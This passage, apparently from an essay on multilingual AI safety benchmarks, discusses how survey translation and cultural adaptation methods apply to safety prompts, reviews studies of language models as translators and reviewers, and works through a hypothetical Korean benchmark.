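Unlike a Korean who answers a Korean questionnaire, a language model doesn't belong to the culture for which the questionnaire was adapted, so survey practice may not carry over to it. Tests designed for people often don't work as intended on models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reviews the evidence, including a study in which three models took a personality questionnaire. The models tended to agree with both statements and their opposites,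 and their answers lacked the factor structure found in people, even where Cronbach's alpha looked acceptable.

This is a good reason not to interpret a model's personality scores like a person's. But a safety benchmark doesn't have to assume that the model has a human trait. It records what the model does when somebody asks for something harmful. The person asking, the possible victim and the law all belong to a particular society, so writing the prompts and scoring the responses requires cultural knowledge.

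The objection does change what each check can establish. Interviews with Koreans can show whether a prompt sounds like something a Korean would type and what harm an answer might do, but finding out how a model will react to the wording requires data from models.

Models can also give different answers in different languages for reasons other than a bad translation. In *AIPsychoBench* (2025), which gave psychological scales to models in several languages, scores on a subscale about God's love averaged 20.2% higher in Arabic than in English. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a political questionnaire in its official Spanish and French versions and in new machine translations. The broad differences between languages remained, so the official wording was not their main cause. Some individual results depended on the translation,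 including the gap between French and English on economic questions for GPT-4o and Mistral Large.

Benchmark builders could use this method routinely, because TRAPD already produces two independent draft translations and a model can answer both. If a result appears with only one draft, the wording probably caused it.

### Worst cases and averages

Many safety testers want to find the worst thing a model will do, so they don't need an average. One response with working instructions for a weapon is a serious finding in any language, even if the prompt has no equivalent in other languages. Chouldechova and colleagues describe such testing as a kind of "existence proof" and exempt it from their argument.

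The first premise doesn't apply to this kind of search. Local knowledge still matters, because someone has to know where to look and whether the instructions would work. Measurement becomes important again when the testers find nothing. Suppose a model answers a certain request unsafely once in a hundred attempts in both English and Swahili. Testers who try 392 times, a number that Chouldechova and colleagues take from a published experiment, have a 98% chance of seeing at least one unsafe response. Testers who try ten times have about a 10% chance. If the English team tried 392 times and the Swahili team tried ten, the model would probably look unsafe in English and safe in Swahili. Anyone who uses worst-case tests to compare languages therefore needs comparable prompts and equal effort.

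### Universal harms and local changes

The second premise is well supported, for example by the hexagon question that contains its own answer in some languages. One can accept it and still doubt that it matters much for safety, because many harms are the same everywhere. For example, the native speakers who wrote the Aya prompts labelled about two-thirds of them "global".

For these harms, a close translation is usually the right choice, and adding local names would only introduce new differences. But even when a harm is universal, the translated prompt may not be equivalent and the scoring may not be equally accurate. Stealing a car is a crime in Bangladesh too, yet the Bengali version of the hot-wiring prompt was a question about how to warm up a car. The objection is a good reason to change less content, but the team still has to check the translation and the scoring.

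Adapting a prompt to local conditions often makes its results no longer comparable across languages, as when the Hindi team replaced an account number with a payment system. A team can still make comparisons by keeping a set of closely translated prompts and reporting the local ones separately. Most multinational surveys have avoided mixing translated and local questions because it is hard to prove that local questions are equivalent. A team doesn't face this problem if it uses its local prompts only to describe safety in one country.

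### Language models as translators

The third premise is that the work takes certain knowledge, not that people have to supply it. Language models can write in many languages, and their training text covers law, customs and survey methods. CultureGuard already uses models to adapt prompts without human input. If models do this well enough, a team may need far fewer experts.

Two early studies from 2024 tested whether language models could help with survey translation. In *Exploring the Potential Role of Generative AI in the TRAPD Procedure*, Metheney and Yehle (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 what would be hard to translate in 282 English survey questions. Their prompts specified readers in Spain, readers in mainland China or no audience. They then classified all 8,460 statements in the output. More than a third concerned concepts that people understand differently, and about 13% matched no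 recognised translation problem.

Naming China made the models much more likely to warn about sensitive topics, which is plausible. Naming either country also made useless statements more common, though the researchers had expected fewer. They did not test whether the warnings were correct, so the study shows that models can produce comments that look relevant, but not how much a translator should trust them.

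*Questionnaires for Everyone* (Haavisto and Welsch, 2024) describes a tool that combines machine translation with feedback from GPT-4. Twenty Portuguese speakers used it to translate a ten-item personality questionnaire. GPT-4 rated their translations 99.75 out of 100 on average, and conventional translations of the same questionnaire 97.56.

This is weak evidence that the tool matches conventional methods. The conventional versions were in Chinese, Danish, French and German, and the model that scored the translations had also advised the people making them. In a smaller trial, participants rated their own German at a median of 4 out of 7, yet all seven usable German translations scored 100. Identical scores can't distinguish good translations from mediocre ones. One Portuguese speaker reported that the tool recommended returning to a wording with a different meaning.

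A Danish trial used patients as judges instead. Sørensen, Gram-Hanssen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing ChatGPT-4 and Human Translation of an Outcome Questionnaire*, had GPT-4 translate a questionnaire for hernia patients, and an expert helped correct minor errors. Human translators made another version using back-translation and a committee. Twenty patients rated both without knowing which was which, and 18 preferred the human version.

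The researchers then interviewed ten patients about each version and revised it. In the second round of ratings, from 18 patients, the two versions no longer differed significantly. Nine still preferred the human version, two preferred GPT-4's and seven had no preference. A trial this small could easily miss a modest difference, and nobody tested whether the two versions produce the same scores. Still, the trial suggests that revising a machine translation after interviews can fix much of what is wrong with it.

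The quality of machine translation also depends on the language. *Can machine translation match human expertise?* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared machine translations of patient questionnaires with existing human translations, using a similarity score from 0 to 1. GPT-4 scored 0.91 in Dutch and 0.31 in Arabic. Good wording can score low if it differs from the human translator's, so the Arabic score may understate the translation's quality.

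When Lu and colleagues machine-translated GPT-4's and professional translators' versions back into English, GPT-4's matched the original more closely, scoring 0.81 against 0.76. Literal translations also do well on this test, so a team relying on back-translation could mistake a more literal translation for a better one. The researchers advise against replacing human translators.

The remaining errors are often the ones that matter for adaptation. Sorato and Zavala-Rojas (2025), in *Evaluating the Feasibility of Using ChatGPT for Cross-cultural Survey Translation*, gave GPT-4o mini 26 survey items chosen for their difficulty. Its German translation was largely similar to one by a team following TRAPD. The model had trouble with gender, country-specific terms such as job titles, and instructions to interviewers.

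All four of these translation experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones probably translate better. But the experiments mainly concern word choice, and there is much less evidence about whether a model can decide that a question should change. *More Parameters Than Populations* (2025), a review of language models in survey research, describes translation as well explored and cross-lingual adaptation as under-investigated.

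### Language models as reviewers and test respondents

*Can Generative AI Enhance Spanish Questionnaire Translation Review?* (Goerman, Dearstyne and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent experiment at the US Census Bureau that compared gpt-5-mini with teams of human reviewers. Both reviewed Spanish versions of parts of two surveys, and the model's instructions were based on the reviewers' training materials.

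| Human and model recommendations | Cases |
|---|---|
| The same | 1 |
| Partly in agreement | 15 |
| Different | 44 |
| From only one side | 69 |

The model and the human reviewers fully agreed only once, about a wrong translation of "LED lightbulbs". In some cases the model proposed another word while the reviewers wanted to change the answer options, which is more of a measurement question. Goerman and colleagues have not yet assessed the quality of the model's recommendations. The model may have found real problems that people missed or objected to good translations, but either way its review could not replace theirs.

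*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that models have particular trouble with minor errors and with text in the wrong language or variant. The Cantonese team in the ten-language exercise had to deal with such text because its translation tool kept producing Mandarin.

Models may be more useful for finding badly designed questions. In *LLMs for survey pretesting* (2026), the best set-up for simulated cognitive interviewing found 75% of the known problems in 20 deliberately flawed questions and raised few false alarms. That would be a cheap way to improve a source version before translation. But the researchers had planted those flaws, so the test doesn't show whether models can find problems that question writers don't anticipate, such as the Guatemalan women's associations with the word *bares*.

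Researchers have also used models to simulate survey respondents. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, had GPT-4.1 answer as each of 1,271 Baltimore-area residents, based on that resident's answers to an earlier survey. They registered the model's predictions for 22 new questions before anyone had answered those questions, so it could not have memorised the results.

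The simulation ranked the questions by average answer fairly well (a correlation of 0.71) but was worse at predicting which questions would divide people (0.31). The simulated residents also agreed with one another more than the real ones did. A pretest of a translation has to find the minority who misunderstand a question, and a simulation with too little variety could easily leave them out. Bafna and colleagues did not test cognitive pretesting, and their results come from one American area.

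*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) is more discouraging. It compared 37 models as simulated survey respondents, and the best model only matched a statistical method that uses no language model.

### Models that check models

A team can have one model translate, another review and a third score the result. This is fast, but the reviewing and scoring models may miss the errors that the translating model makes. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) describes an automated method for translating benchmarks. As evidence that the method works, it reports that a model judge preferred the new translations to those in Global MMLU and that a small model scored higher on them. The higher scores could mean that the translations are clearer, or that some give away the answer, as "swimming feet" did in the Swedish bird question. People would have to read the items to find out.

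Health researchers already combine models and people in various ways. A Brazilian team used GPT-4o for the first draft in *Translation, Cross-Cultural Adaptation, and Validation of the Storm Fear Questionnaire* and otherwise followed the ITC's guidelines. The Brazilian translation of the *Cosmin reporting guideline for studies on measurement properties of patient-reported outcome measures* used ChatGPT for one draft and a professional for the other. In the Polish project *Using AI in Forward-Backward Translation of Questionnaires*, two AI tools made both drafts.

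Using one draft from a model and one from a person is probably better than using two from different models, because models trained on much of the same text are more likely to make the same mistake.

Checks with respondents can also take little effort. *RealityTest* (2026), a study of whether models admit to being AI, used machine-translated survey materials. Participants reported how well they had understood the scenarios and how natural the language was, and the study compared their answers with those of English speakers. Such questions can reveal stilted language, but not misunderstandings that respondents are unaware of.

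The third premise therefore needs a small change. Models can suggest local harms, list possible problems and produce a second translation, so people don't have to write every draft. The native speakers who checked XL-SafetyBench accepted many harms that models had proposed. But people from the country still have to decide what each prompt should measure and whether it does, because a model's approval is not independent evidence of how they would understand the prompt. This may change as models improve, but a team can find out only by comparing the model's decisions with those of people from the country.

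### Scarce and costly experts

Some teams can't find or afford the right people. Wallach and colleagues reply that consulting social scientists isn't compulsory, but is probably a good idea if the results will affect important decisions. They consider it most useful when a team defines what it wants to measure and when it checks validity, so a team with only a few days of an expert's time could reasonably spend them on those two stages.

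Mohler and colleagues point out that poor translation can ruin an otherwise sound survey by making the data impossible to compare. A team with little money can test fewer prompts but test them properly, or publish its benchmark as a translation and not use it to rank languages.

Models reduce costs least in languages where experts are hardest to find. In the African study, the model judge was much less reliable in Amharic than in Swahili, so an Amharic project would need more human checking than a Swahili one.

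### Sorting seven prompt topics

Suppose a team wants to make a South Korean version of an English safety benchmark. The table sorts six topics from the English set and one that a Korean housing adviser suggested.

| Topic | Decision | Reason | Specialist knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a car without its key | Translate | The crime is the same, but "hot-wire" is an idiom | Car theft |
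| Threatening a former partner by message | Translate | The harm is the same, but the Korean needs a suitable level of politeness | Domestic abuse |
| Finding a stranger's Social Security number | Adapt | The nearest equivalent is the resident registration number | Korean privacy law |
| Posing as the US tax authority in a text message | Adapt | Korea has its own tax authority and typical scams | Fraud investigation |
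| Mocking people from the American South | Write locally | Changing only the place name would produce an insult that no Korean recognises | Regional prejudice in Korea |
| *Jeonse* deposit fraud | Write locally | The English set has no such prompt | Korean housing law |
| Avoiding a background check at an American gun show | Drop | Korea has no counterpart | Korean firearms law |

Every prompt also needs two translators or local writers and a test specialist. Before anyone changes the prompt, the test specialist writes down what it should measure. For the Social Security number, that might be "whether the model helps someone obtain an official identifier that makes identity theft easier". The privacy lawyer can then judge the substitute against that description. The Korean number traditionally includes its holder's date of birth, so part of it is easier to guess, and the adapted prompt is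 not an exact equivalent.

One person can fill several roles. A lawyer who handles fraud cases might cover three rows of the table, and a small team could together meet the ITC's definition of an expert. One member should make the final decisions and record the reason for each, including the decision to drop the gun show.

The team then interviews about ten Koreans of different ages and from different regions. It shows them the prompts and asks questions such as these:

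- What does this person want?
- Who might ask a chatbot for this?
- How would you type it yourself?
- What could someone do with a good answer?

If several people think the threatening message sounds like a business letter, the translators have chosen the wrong level of politeness.

In a second round, the people who will rate the responses score a few examples and explain each decision. They are likely to disagree about *jeonse* fraud, because an explanation of how landlords hide mortgages can help both tenants and fraudsters. The rating guide therefore needs a rule for distinguishing a useful warning from help with a crime. The team then revises the guide and asks the raters to try again.

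Now suppose the finished benchmark has 200 Korean prompts of all three kinds, and the team tests one model.

| Prompts | Number | Unsafe in Korean | Unsafe in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated | 100 | 12 | 10 |
| Adapted | 60 | 9 | – |
| Written locally | 40 | 14 | – |

Only the 100 shared prompts can be compared directly, and their rates are 12% in Korean and 10% in English, a difference that could easily be chance. Comparing the overall Korean rate of 17.5% with the 10% for English would suggest that the model is much less safe in Korean, but the overall rate includes prompts that the two languages don't share. The adapted prompts could support a rougher comparison with their English originals if raters found each pair equally serious.

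The 35% rate on the local prompts has no English counterpart, but it shows that the model often helps with crimes and insults that exist in Korea, a problem a translated benchmark would have missed.

### Annotation guides, filters and training data

The comparison with surveys fits annotation guides, which tell raters how to label responses, even better than it fits benchmarks, because raters read the guide and choose from fixed answers, much as people do with a questionnaire. Translating a label such as "acceptable" can cause the same problem as translating "fair" on a health scale, because the nearest word in another language may be more or less favourable.

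Wallach and colleagues recommend pilot studies to find ambiguities in a guide before the real work starts. The institutes behind the ten-language exercise, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, found one during the exercise and had to add a "not applicable" category for responses that fitted neither label. Cognitive interviews with a few raters in each language might have shown earlier that the category was needed.

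A safety filter, which blocks harmful prompts or responses, is also an instrument, since it gives each text a score and compares it with a threshold. If it scores equally harmful texts differently in two languages, it shows a form of differential item functioning. A threshold that works in English may then block too many harmless messages in Swahili or let through too many harmful ones. Developers can check for this with examples that local raters have labelled. Unlike a survey, a filter has to make the right decision about each message, so developers can give each language its own threshold if that reduces errors, even if the underlying scores are not comparable.

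Survey practice carries over least well to training data, which developers use to change a model's behaviour rather than measure it. Training examples don't need counterparts in other languages or equal difficulty across languages, and varied wording may be useful. A small change in meaning does little harm if the safety label is still right.

Cultural knowledge still matters for the labels. For example, advice to pack an e-cigarette should have a different label for Singapore than for countries that allow e-cigarettes. But developers don't have to show that two sets of training examples are equivalent. They can train a model on each set and compare the models on a benchmark, which must be valid in the target language.
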